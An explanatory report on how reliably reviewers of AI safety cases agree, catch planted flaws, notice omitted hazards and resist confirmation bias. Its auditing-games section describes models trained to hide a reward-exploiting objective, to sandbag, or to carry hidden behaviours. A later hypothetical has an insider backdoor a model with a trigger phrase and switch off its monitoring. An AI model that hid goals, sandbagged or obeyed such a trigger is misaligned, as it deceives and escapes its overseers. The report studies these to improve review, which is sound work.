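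Nobody has compared independent reviews of the same AI safety case. For a first comparison, it would be enough to have a second team review DeepMind's scheming case using Assurance 2.0 and a third review it using ordinary critical reading.

### Scoring against fixed criteria

Agreement is better when assessors have a narrow question and a fixed list of acceptable evidence. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 18 controls (60%) and were within one point on 29 (97%), though two people choosing among the four scores at random would be within one point 62.5% of the time. But weighted versions of kappa, which count a near miss as partial agreement, were 0.58 and 0.73, well above the figures for the cruise control and the collider.

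Most of the assessors' disagreements were about controls that the documents described but no inspectable record backed up. For example, a document might mention scanning for vulnerabilities when nothing in the software forced the scan to happen before a release. One assessor could credit the description while the other refused to. Reviewers of AI companies' safety frameworks often face the same choice, because those frameworks largely describe what a company intends to do.

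### Ratings of AI companies' frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI rated the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. One researcher did the first scoring in three of the four subject areas, and another did it in the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them "until disagreements were minimal."

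This procedure probably corrected some mistakes, but it did not measure how much the raters differed. The second pair of researchers also reviewed existing scores, and people who have seen a colleague's score and reasons are likely to give a similar score. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree, and they publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score. An outsider could therefore redo a random sample of 100 scores without looking at the originals and calculate the agreement in a few days.

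A little disagreement between reviewers could erase the small differences in the ranking. Anthropic scored 34% overall and OpenAI 33%, while Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. In the middle of the scale, the possible scores for a criterion are 25%, 50% and 75%. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, moving one of them by one step would change a company's total by about 0.4 points, so three such changes would erase a one-point lead. The gap between Anthropic and Cohere, which scored 8%, is much too wide to disappear this way.

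Other raters have put Google DeepMind clearly ahead of Meta. AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard, gave them 20% and 5%, respectively. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference from their own ratings to scope, because they rated only the written commitments while others also counted factors such as safety research. That is a good explanation for much of the disagreement.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to isolating differences between raters. To grade safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but had its own panel assign the scores. The panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, whereas SaferAI had ranked Meta above Google DeepMind. Differences in scope explain less of the disagreement here, but both companies had updated their frameworks between the two assessments, so the panel may have been judging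 different documents.

Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas for the index, though not every expert graded every area. The Future of Life Institute publishes the average grades but keeps individual grades confidential, so an average of C could mean that every expert gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. Each expert could decide how much weight to give the indicators within an area, so two experts could read the evidence the same way and still give different grades.

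This matters most near a grade boundary. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with an average of 2.28, when a C+ starts at 2.3. If all seven experts had graded every area and one of them had graded OpenAI a third of a grade higher throughout, the average would have been 2.32 and OpenAI would have kept its C+. The panel had also gained a new member since the previous edition. Readers could better tell whether OpenAI had done worse or the panel had become stricter if the institute published the individual grades without names and reported separately how the returning members' grades had changed.

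## How many known flaws do expert reviewers catch?

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, as the two hospital teams were when both overlooked missed doses. To measure how much reviewers miss, experimenters plant flaws in a document and count how many the reviewers find.

### Detection and false alarms

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of planted flaws that they find. A reviewer who objected to every sentence would score 100%, so the experimenter also needs the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound passages that the reviewer wrongly objects to. Suppose two people review an argument with ten flawed steps and ten sound ones:

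| Reviewer | Flawed steps flagged | Sound steps flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Lenient | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The strict reviewer catches more flaws but is no better at telling flawed steps from sound ones. Psychologists measure that ability with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.84 for 20%. Both reviewers therefore have a d′ of 0.84, and someone who guessed would have a d′ of 0. A company that replaced the lenient reviewer with the strict one would get fewer false acceptances and more false rejections. It would need a reviewer with a higher d′ to reduce both.

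### The trial that never appeared

In 2006, Greenwell and colleagues announced a series of controlled trials of this kind for safety arguments, to test whether their taxonomy of 33 fallacies made reviewers more accurate. Students and professional engineers would mark the fallacious arguments in a set, and the researchers would compare the scores of people who had the taxonomy with those of a control group.

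They do not seem to have published any results, and no one else appears to have published a trial that tests safety case reviewers on planted flaws. The closest substitutes are tests that medical journal editors have run on their own reviewers, and experiments in which AI researchers hide a fault in a model and ask others to find it.

### Errors planted in medical papers

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, wrote a fictitious paper about a migraine treatment with 10 major errors in it. They sent it to the reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 replied. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a real paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran the largest trial, with 607 *BMJ* reviewers.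 They sent each reviewer three papers over the course of the study, with nine major errors in each.

| Trial | Flaws planted | Average found | Share found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major | 3.4 | 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |

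The averages are similar even though the trials used different papers and errors, but individual reviewers varied more. In Godlee's trial, the best reviewers found five of the eight weaknesses and the worst found none, according to the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997).

Some of the missed errors were fundamental. In the migraine paper, 68% of reviewers did not realize that the results failed to support the conclusions, which is like not noticing that a safety case's top claim does not follow from its evidence. *BMJ* reviewers were best at spotting biased randomization, a textbook error in clinical trials, and worse at noticing problems with the study's context. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection found the biased randomization, compared with less than 40% of the others.

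Godlee and colleagues also tested whether review conditions mattered. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed how many weaknesses reviewers found. A group that did not know it was part of a study did not perform significantly differently either. But reviewers who could not see the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection, though the confidence interval just reached "no difference". Reviewers' verdicts can apparently shift without any change in how many flaws they find.

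### Training helped a little, for a while

The *BMJ* reviewers took part in a training trial in which one group attended a workshop, another received a self-teaching package and a control group received neither. Both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group soon afterward, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to ASAPbio, a nonprofit that keeps a registry of experiments in peer review. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection.

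That last result is hard to interpret because every test paper contained serious errors, so rejecting any of them was reasonable. Training may have made reviewers better at recognizing bad papers, or just more inclined to reject any paper. The experimenters could have distinguished these two effects by including some sound papers.

Other trials give little reason to expect more from short courses. Cochrane, which compiles reviews of medical evidence, examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, although results varied considerably between trials.

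### Two hours or three months

Journal reviewers spend much less time on a review than safety case reviewers do. *BMJ* reviewers in the training trial spent a little under two hours on a paper, while the people who reviewed DeepMind's scheming case spent roughly 100 hours each over three months.

Even this much extra time is unlikely to reveal every flaw, because a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognize a flaw will probably miss it again on the fifth reading. If every two hours gave a reviewer an independent 30% chance of spotting each remaining flaw, they would find 83% of the flaws in ten hours (1 − 0.7^5) and practically all of them in 100. That calculation is too optimistic because the chances are not independent. The DeepMind reviewers' early notes already contained many of their final concerns, which also suggests that extra time adds less than the calculation implies. The extra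 time is probably most useful for things journal reviewers rarely do, such as reading transcripts or questioning the developer.

Journal reviewers also have less reason to be thorough than safety reviewers, who are supposed to list everything the developer needs to fix. A journal reviewer who finds a fatal error can recommend rejection and stop, so the medical figures probably underestimate how many flaws those reviewers could have found.

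Other differences could make flaws harder to catch in safety cases. Safety cases can be much longer than medical papers, so there is more text in which to overlook something. Many of the planted errors also broke medicine's settled rules for running and reporting trials, and AI safety cases have no rules as settled. The 25–34% range therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate for safety cases, but it does make it unsafe to assume that experts who read a document carefully have found most of its serious errors.

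### Faults hidden in models

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden fault into a model and other teams investigate the model without knowing what the fault is. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Of the four teams that looked for this hidden objective, three had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and its training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed.

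This is only weak evidence for the common-sense view that auditors need deep access. If access made no difference and one team in four was going to fail anyway, the team with the least access would have had a 25% chance of being the one that failed. The game also could not measure false alarms, because teams investigated only one model and it did have a hidden objective.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models, and the auditors did much worse. The auditing team had to decide which of five models were sandbagging. Two were sandbagging and three were harmless, but the opposing team had given some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

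The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, which exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. Flagging every model would also have got two right, and flagging none would have got three. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a general false alarm rate can't be estimated from one auditing team and so few models. The opposing team had also designed the models to defeat the auditors, so accidental faults may be easier to identify.

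*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger successor, but it uses an AI agent as the auditor. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. The scoring was lenient in that the agent could make ten guesses per run with no penalty for wrong ones. Every model had a hidden behavior, so this benchmark does not measure false alarms either.

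The results depended heavily on which behavior the researchers had planted. Using chat alone, the agent identified a behavior related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and one related to deferring to users in 17 of 64. A study that planted only one of these could have reported a detection rate of either 94% or 27%, depending on which it used. METR raised the same problem when Anthropic's auditors found a planted fault that was common and easy to trigger.

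Auditors investigate the model itself, while a safety case reviewer mostly reads the developer's account of such investigations. The games are therefore most useful for judging audit results that a safety case cites as evidence. If a developer writes "our auditors found no hidden goals", a reviewer can ask how often the same auditors find planted goals, and how often they report hidden goals in a model that has none. The games do not test whether the reviewer would notice that the developer had left out those figures.

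### A planted-flaw trial for AI safety cases

Researchers could run the missing trial without a frontier model. They could write a 30-page safety case for an imaginary model, such as M in the first section, and attach test reports and transcripts. They would choose 20 steps in the argument and write a sound and a flawed version of each. Each reviewer would get the flawed version of ten steps, chosen at random, and the sound version of the other ten.

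This arrangement works even though a safety case has no fixed number of places where a flaw could be, and even if the "sound" versions are imperfect, as they surely would be. If 70% of reviewers object to a step in its flawed version and 40% object to it in its sound version, the planted flaw accounts for the extra 30 percentage points. The experimenters should edit both versions equally, so that flawed passages do not stand out, and add some harmless oddities, as the team that built the sandbagging models did.

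For *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, researchers created ten errors per medical paper by deliberately breaking reporting guidelines. Without comparable guidelines for AI, the best source of realistic flaws is the reviews that already exist. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* mentions an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, and steps with no written justification. In M's case, the flaws might include:

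- The top claim covers a year, but the forecast of M's progress covers six months.
- "Serious help" with a biological weapon has a weaker meaning in the claim than in the test.
- The outside testers examined an earlier version of M.
- A transcript shows that the testing tool crashed, but the developer counts the crash as a failure by M.
- The developer counts nine near-identical tests as independent evidence.
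- The case never considers that someone might steal M and remove its safeguards.

Half the reviewers would list defeaters step by step, and the other half would review the case however they normally do. Suppose reviewers' detection rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is plausible because chance alone would produce about 14 with ten flaws and a 30% detection rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between the methods, each group would need:

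2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/15)² ≈ 28 reviewers

The experiment would need 56 people. At two days each, they would work 112 days in total, about one and a half times what the DeepMind review took. Detecting a 10-point difference would take 63 people per group, which may be more than such a small field can supply. Some people will also drop out. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 131 of the 167 people who registered completed the training and the review. At that rate, the experimenters would have to sign up 72 people to end up with 56.

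Reviewers would hand in their notes after two hours and again at the end, which would show how much the extra time helps and allow a rough comparison with the medical trials. Two scorers, who would not know which version each reviewer had read, would count a flaw as found only if the reviewer identified the right step and explained what was wrong with it. The study would also need to report how well the scorers agreed, because the experts who scored machine-written defeaters barely agreed on which ones gave a good reason.

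The reviewers' overall verdicts need a separate test, since every version of the main case would deserve to fail. Each reviewer could judge a few short cases, some with one fatal flaw and some with none, to measure rates of false acceptance and false rejection. If the reviewers who listed defeaters caught more flaws in the main case without objecting to more sound steps, developers would have a good reason to require listing defeaters. If they caught more flaws but also objected to more sound steps, and d′ stayed the same, listing defeaters would only have made them stricter.

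## Why can an argument look complete when something is missing?

Most of the flaws suggested for the planted-flaw trial leave something in the text for a reviewer to find, such as a crash that the developer counts as a failure by M. But a safety case that never considers the theft of M has no faulty line to find. The reviewer has to notice the omission, and experiments suggest that even experts are bad at this.

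### Why checking each step is not enough

Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, describes reasoning that most safety arguments contain in some form:

1. The developer searched for hazards adequately.
2. The developer has dealt with every hazard it found.
3. Therefore, the developer has dealt with every hazard.

A reviewer can confirm line 2 for each hazard and learn nothing about the hazards nobody found. The developer could make the conclusion follow necessarily by changing line 1 to "the developer found every hazard". But as Graydon points out, this only moves the uncertainty from the inference to the premise, and someone still has to show that the premise is true.

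Moving the gap into a premise is still useful, because a reviewer can challenge a premise. In the case for M, the developer claims that M could cause a catastrophe *only* by crossing one of two red lines. A reviewer can attach a defeater to that claim of completeness. If the developer had gone straight from "M cannot do these two things" to "M is safe", the gap would be just as large but much easier to miss. Neither version offers evidence that there are only two routes to catastrophe.

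### A car that will not start

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They gave college students a fault tree, which is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw a pruned tree with three of the six named branches missing. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch causes. The researchers warned them that the named categories probably did not cover everything.

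Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "other" and a combined 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief. Students who did not see those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "other", but they attributed only 14.0%.

The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The "if forgotten" column in the table shows what the result would have been if people had forgotten the missing branches entirely and divided the 100 failures among the remaining branches in the same proportions as before.

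| Group and missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", if forgotten | "Other", actual | "Other", correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students in the first row came very close to total forgetting. They also raised the battery's share from 26.4% to 43.2%, which is what forgetting would produce.

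The mechanics got about a third of the way from total forgetting to the correct answer, while students with the same tree got 4% of the way. Slovic and colleagues understate this difference when they call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The mechanics' result is still poor for professionals, although only 29 of them took part.

A second study found that people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. If safety case reviewers do the same, leaving out a hazard would lower their estimate of the total risk.

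"Correct" here means only consistent with the estimates of people who saw the full tree. Their estimate for "other" may also have been too low, since nobody showed them whatever the full tree left out.

### What makes people forget

The original explanation was availability, meaning that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. People can think of particular faults when they read "ignition system" but of very few when they read "all other problems".

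Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested availability against two other explanations, ambiguity and credibility. Under ambiguity, someone who sees no ignition branch might file an ignition fault under "battery", so a low figure for "other" is not really a mistake. Under credibility, people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was, and separately studied which causes people could think of and how they sorted them. They found that availability was the broad problem and ambiguity sometimes added to it, but credibility caused none of the underestimate. If the same is true of safety cases, telling reviewers to trust the developer less will not make them notice missing branches.

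*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) proposes another cause, based on five studies. People seem to start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. The bias was weaker in people who knew the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* replicated a related 2003 experiment and also found support for the effect, though it depended more on context than expected.

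Equal shares cannot fully explain the car experiment. A pruned tree has four categories, so each would start at 25%. A student who began there and moved partway toward 46.8% would have ended above 25%, not at 14%.

The effect is still a reason to be wary of how a developer divides up its threats. If there are two categories, "misuse" and "other", an equal share for "other" is a half. If the developer splits misuse into six categories, that share falls to a seventh, even though nobody has learned anything new about the other threats.

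### Feeling that one knows enough

People often do not realize that they are missing information. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another school. A control group read arguments for both options, while everyone else read about half of that information, favoring one side. Both groups considered their information about equally adequate and felt equally competent to decide, but the decisions of people with partial information depended heavily on which side it favored. The participants were members of the public with no duty to look for omissions, so professional reviewers may do better.

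People also overrate how well they understand what they do see. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, had people rate how well they understood devices such as zippers and flush toilets. After writing out how some of the devices work, participants lowered their ratings. Across 12 studies, this illusion of explanatory depth was much stronger for explanations than for facts or stories, and strongest where people could see the mechanism. A neat diagram of a monitoring system might have a similar effect on a reviewer. Reviewers can test their understanding with little effort by writing out, step by step, how the system would stop a particular attack.

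### Checks that could not have found the problem

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that provides assurance even where none is warranted. They find it in both past accidents and everyday safety work. A check has probative value if its result would probably have been different had the system been unsafe.

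Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the case for M omits a serious route to harm. The reviewer spends two weeks checking the biology and hacking tests and finds them sound. The tests would have been just as sound if a third route existed, so the reviewer should still put the chance of an omission at 20%. But after finding no problems in two weeks of work, the reviewer might naturally feel more confident about the whole case.

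Suppose there is a 20% chance that the case omits a route, and outsiders search for missing routes with a method that would find one 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of an omission falls to about 9% (0.08 / 0.88). Before starting any check, the reviewer can ask what result would count against the case. If no result would, the time is better spent elsewhere.

### Do diagrams or formal logic help the reader?

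The fault tree experiments suggest that people focus on the branches shown in the diagram. They do not show that diagrams are worse than prose, because no group read the same causes written out as prose.

Some engineers propose going beyond diagrams and writing safety arguments in formal logic so that a computer can check them. Graydon searched four digital libraries for such proposals and examined 20 papers. None gave substantial evidence of a benefit, or even of a problem that formal logic would solve.

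A proof checker cannot verify that a list of hazards matches the real world. Graydon illustrates the limits of such software with a fictional company, Desert Bank. Given that banks are next to rivers and that Desert Bank is a bank, the software "proves" that the company is next to a river. Graydon also examined the fallacies that Greenwell's two reviewers had found in real safety cases. None of the seven kinds was strictly a fault of logical form, and five of the 45 instances were omissions of key evidence.

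Rushby has suggested that reviewers use such software to ask "what if" questions, for instance by removing an assumption and seeing how the proof fails. This would show how much the argument depends on each written assumption, but reviewers can't use this method to test assumptions the developer never wrote down.

Formal notation could make omissions harder to catch. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may not read symbolic logic, and an operator who has seen a system fail in an unusual way may be the person most likely to notice a missing hazard. Graydon proposed an experiment in which people from these backgrounds would read a formal or informal version of the same argument while researchers measured their speed and comprehension, but the paper does not report that the experiment was run. Because a comprehension test covers only what is written, the experimenters would need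 to delete some hazards and count how many the readers identify as missing.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find very little research on whether safety case methods work. They repeat seven claims from an earlier review, including that safety cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. That review relied on published literature and on interviews about people's own experience, but practitioners are badly placed to say how much their own work leaves out.

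### A criminal and a misaligned model

An argument is especially likely to omit a combination of two threats when it lists each one separately. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables were not kept apart. An engineer who assessed the five systems one at a time could have found each one sound.

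An AI safety case can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer wants to release N, a more capable model than M, and lists two threats:

- **Misuse:** Criminals will get no serious help from N, because it refuses harmful requests in 99.9% of tests.
- **Misalignment:** Even if N had harmful goals, it could not do serious harm alone, because it has no passwords and cannot get around the company's monitoring.

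Both arguments may be sound and still leave out a case. Suppose a criminal employee has secretly trained N to obey anyone who types a certain phrase. N refuses everyone else, so it passes the refusal tests. The employee can also give N passwords and switch off the monitoring, so N is no longer acting alone. The developer has considered a bad person using a good model and a bad model acting without human help, but not a bad person working with a bad model.

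The gap is easier to see if the developer crosses the two questions:

| | N has no harmful goals | N has harmful goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **User means well** | No deliberate threat | Misalignment argument |
| **User means harm** | Misuse argument | Nothing |

The table includes all four combinations of these two answers, so nobody has to remember them all. But it covers only the questions somebody chose to ask, and those leave out several models working together. Ruling out deliberate threats also doesn't rule out accidental ones. DeepMind's reviewers illustrated this with the CrowdStrike outage, in which an ordinary mistake crashed millions of computers.

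### Listing hazards before reading the developer's list

If seeing some branches makes reviewers overlook the missing ones, a reviewer should write a list of hazards before seeing the developer's. The reviewer would need a description of the system and its intended use, which the developer could supply as a separate document. This remedy follows from the research on availability, but none of the studies above tested it on a safety case. DeepMind's reviewers worked out their four routes to severe harm after reading DeepMind's paper, so their experience doesn't show whether the remedy works.

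*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports an experiment in which people who came up with more causes of failure gave "other" a smaller share than people who came up with fewer. Thinking of more causes felt harder, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few causes were left. A reviewer who struggles to think of a twentieth hazard might likewise become too confident that the developer's list is complete.

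In further experiments, this sense of difficulty mainly influenced people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. They were also less biased by missing branches, though they still adjusted too little for them. So people who know similar systems well are probably the best choice to write the lists, and they should judge the developer's list by comparing it with their own rather than by how hard theirs was to write.

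A reviewer's own list can still have the same hole as the developer's, just as both hospital teams left out missed doses.

Researchers could test the remedy by repeating the car experiment with a safety case. One group would read a case that lists six threats, and another would read the same case with three removed. Half of each group would first write their own list of threats, and then everyone would estimate how much of the total risk comes from threats the case doesn't list. If the remedy works, the people who wrote a list should assign much more of the missing risk to unlisted threats than the people who didn't.

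### Asking the developer to argue for completeness

The developer can also explicitly claim that its list of hazards is complete and support that claim with evidence. Under Assurance 2.0, any unresolved defeater against that claim would then block the top claim.

A box labeled "completeness" can reassure people whatever evidence is in it. For example, the evidence might be that ten experts attended a two-day workshop, which would be true whether or not they missed something. This is another example of probative blindness, and the extra box in the diagram makes the case look more thorough.

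Better evidence would come from a test that the list could fail, like the comparison of the hospital teams' lists with incident reports. An AI developer could freeze its list for six months, then publish the share of new incidents that fit it. A low share would show that the list is incomplete, but a high share would be weaker evidence that it is complete, because the causes of everyday incidents may differ from those of catastrophes.

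For rare catastrophes, the developer could describe the system to outside teams without showing them its list of hazards, and report how many hazards they found that were not on it. It could then replace "we have identified every route to severe harm" with a claim that the evidence supports, such as "two outside teams searched for a month and found no serious route that we had not listed".

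## How does confirmation bias affect reviewers, and what counters it?

Reviewers can also miss a danger because they expect the system to be safe. People with confirmation bias look for evidence that supports a conclusion they already favor, or interpret evidence as supporting it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that safety cases encourage this bias and that regulators should not base certification on them.

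### Leveson's argument

According to Leveson, in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, people can always find a way to argue that a system is safe, whether or not it is. If a company asks engineers to prove safety, they will concentrate on the evidence that helps them do it, so the finished document will contain mostly that evidence. A regulator who reads it may then adopt the writers' outlook instead of challenging it, according to Andrew Rae's summary of Leveson's view in *NYTimes* (2014), an email discussion among safety engineers named after a newspaper article.

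Leveson wants engineers to look for hazards during design, when they can still remove the ones they find. But in a 2020 talk, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020), she called it "futile" to use hazard analysis to prove that a system is safe.

Her argument covers author bias and reviewer anchoring, both of which are easy to confuse with outside pressure. Suppose M gets most of the way into a practice network in one of its hacking tests and then stops. An engineer who expects M to fail may write "failed" and move on, which is author bias. A reviewer who has just read "M failed all 50 tasks" may open the transcript, look for the failure and find it. This is anchoring, because the reviewer starts from the author's framing and doesn't move far enough away from it.

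Another reviewer may see how close M came and approve the case anyway, because the release is on Friday and the company will soon choose a reviewer for its next model. This reviewer understands the evidence, so changing who hires the reviewer might help where advice about keeping an open mind would not.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a British reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refueling and reached a hot-air duct. The crew could not get to that part of the aircraft, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

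The Nimrod's danger came from design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, many years before the defense company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to the inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73, the hazard that included the hot duct, was both. The company gave its customer the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable".

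The independent adviser was another defense company, QinetiQ. It never clarified its role, and it sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting. It then signed off on BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports. When the inquiry published its findings, BAE Systems said the cause of the accident would never finally be determined, and QinetiQ said it would learn from the report, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

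The ministry was also under heavy pressure. Its logistics organization aimed to cut costs by 20% in five years and ran more than 900 cost-saving initiatives, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Meanwhile, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased demands on the aircraft. *XV230 Chapter 13*, from the inquiry's report, concludes that safety "slipped off the top of the agenda."

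The assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway is a clear example of author's bias. But QinetiQ can't have been anchored by reports it had not read, and BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose the open hazards. Anyone who had counted those hazards would have had a good reason to refuse the case. The accident therefore shows that a review is of little use when everyone assumes the answer, but it provides little evidence of how a diligent reader responds to a one-sided argument.

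Leveson's slides state that the inquiry blamed the accident primarily on the use of safety cases. This goes further than the inquiry's summary, which blames the design flaws, all three organizations and the years of cuts, and says that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave (2017) still called safety cases "invaluable" in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

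Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod Review, shares some of Leveson's criticisms. He found that military safety cases tended to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking how hazards might make it unsafe, and that audits tended to check the process rather than the substance. He wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" and give the people who operate and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base had been involved in writing its safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

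### Would other kinds of regulation be less biased?

Leveson developed her criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Peter Wilkinson, who had helped develop Britain's safety case rules for offshore oil, wrote a reply with the same title while advising the US Chemical Safety Board on the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In the reply, which is on the board's website, he accepts her point about confirmation bias and says it is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on rigorously challenging each case.

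This is a good answer if the regulator has the staff and authority to do it. The Nimrod safety case also had a nominally independent adviser, which did not prevent it from failing.

Wilkinson also disputes Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, pointing out that she gives no source. But the British figures he refers to begin in the late 1990s, several years after the rules took effect, so they can't show whether accidents became rarer. He concedes that it is hard to separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of everything else that changed.

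Habli and colleagues consider the bias criticism credible, but they think the important question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. A company can't spend the same money on both a safety case and other safety work, such as meeting detailed technical standards. Habli and colleagues found little serious research comparing safety cases with the alternatives. Without it, even a proven bias would not settle whether regulators should give up safety cases, because the alternative might be just as biased or worse in some other way.

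Leveson would rather have regulators prescribe what developers must do. In the *NYTimes* discussion, Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway, objected that every regime is vulnerable to confirmation bias because developers can choose which facts to present. He had already pointed out that a company can produce beautiful paperwork for a review that achieved nothing. Leveson replied that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the developer does not choose what to show the regulator.

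Both arguments apply to M. If a regulator required the developer to run and report 50 specific hacking tests, the developer could not leave out the ones M passed. But the rule wouldn't make the testers try hard to get M to succeed, and testers who expect M to fail may give up early.

Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist at Bielefeld University, objects to the term "confirmation bias". In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), another email discussion, he reserves it for people who act on a belief and then grow more convinced of it simply because the world seems to fit. Leveson replied that psychologists do not define it this way. A reviewer who favors reassuring evidence is a problem under either definition, so the choice of name matters little here.

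Ladkin makes a better objection: assessors read much the same documents whether or not a safety case is required. He knows of companies that submit the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities, who do not ask for a safety case, and to regulators who do. He works closely with six to twelve assessors and has noticed no difference in how they approach the two kinds of assessment. These are one person's impressions, but the reasoning is sound for reviewers. It applies less well to people who write safety cases, because the rules affect which evidence they gather.

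Ladkin also cites a study that he says found confirmation bias played no role in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. Even if it did find that, a fallacy is a fault in what the author wrote, whereas Leveson is worried about negative evidence the author never considered.

### Considering the opposite

Psychologists have found that people interpret evidence to suit what they already believe. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and one finding that it doesn't. Students with no special instructions thought better of the study that agreed with them. Telling students to be as fair and unbiased as possible did little to change this. The bias fell much more in another group, who were told to ask themselves at each step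 whether they would have rated the same study the same way if it had found the opposite.

In a second experiment, people assessing someone's personality tended to look for signs that would confirm the idea they started with. Drawing their attention to the opposite personality corrected this better than asking them to be fair.

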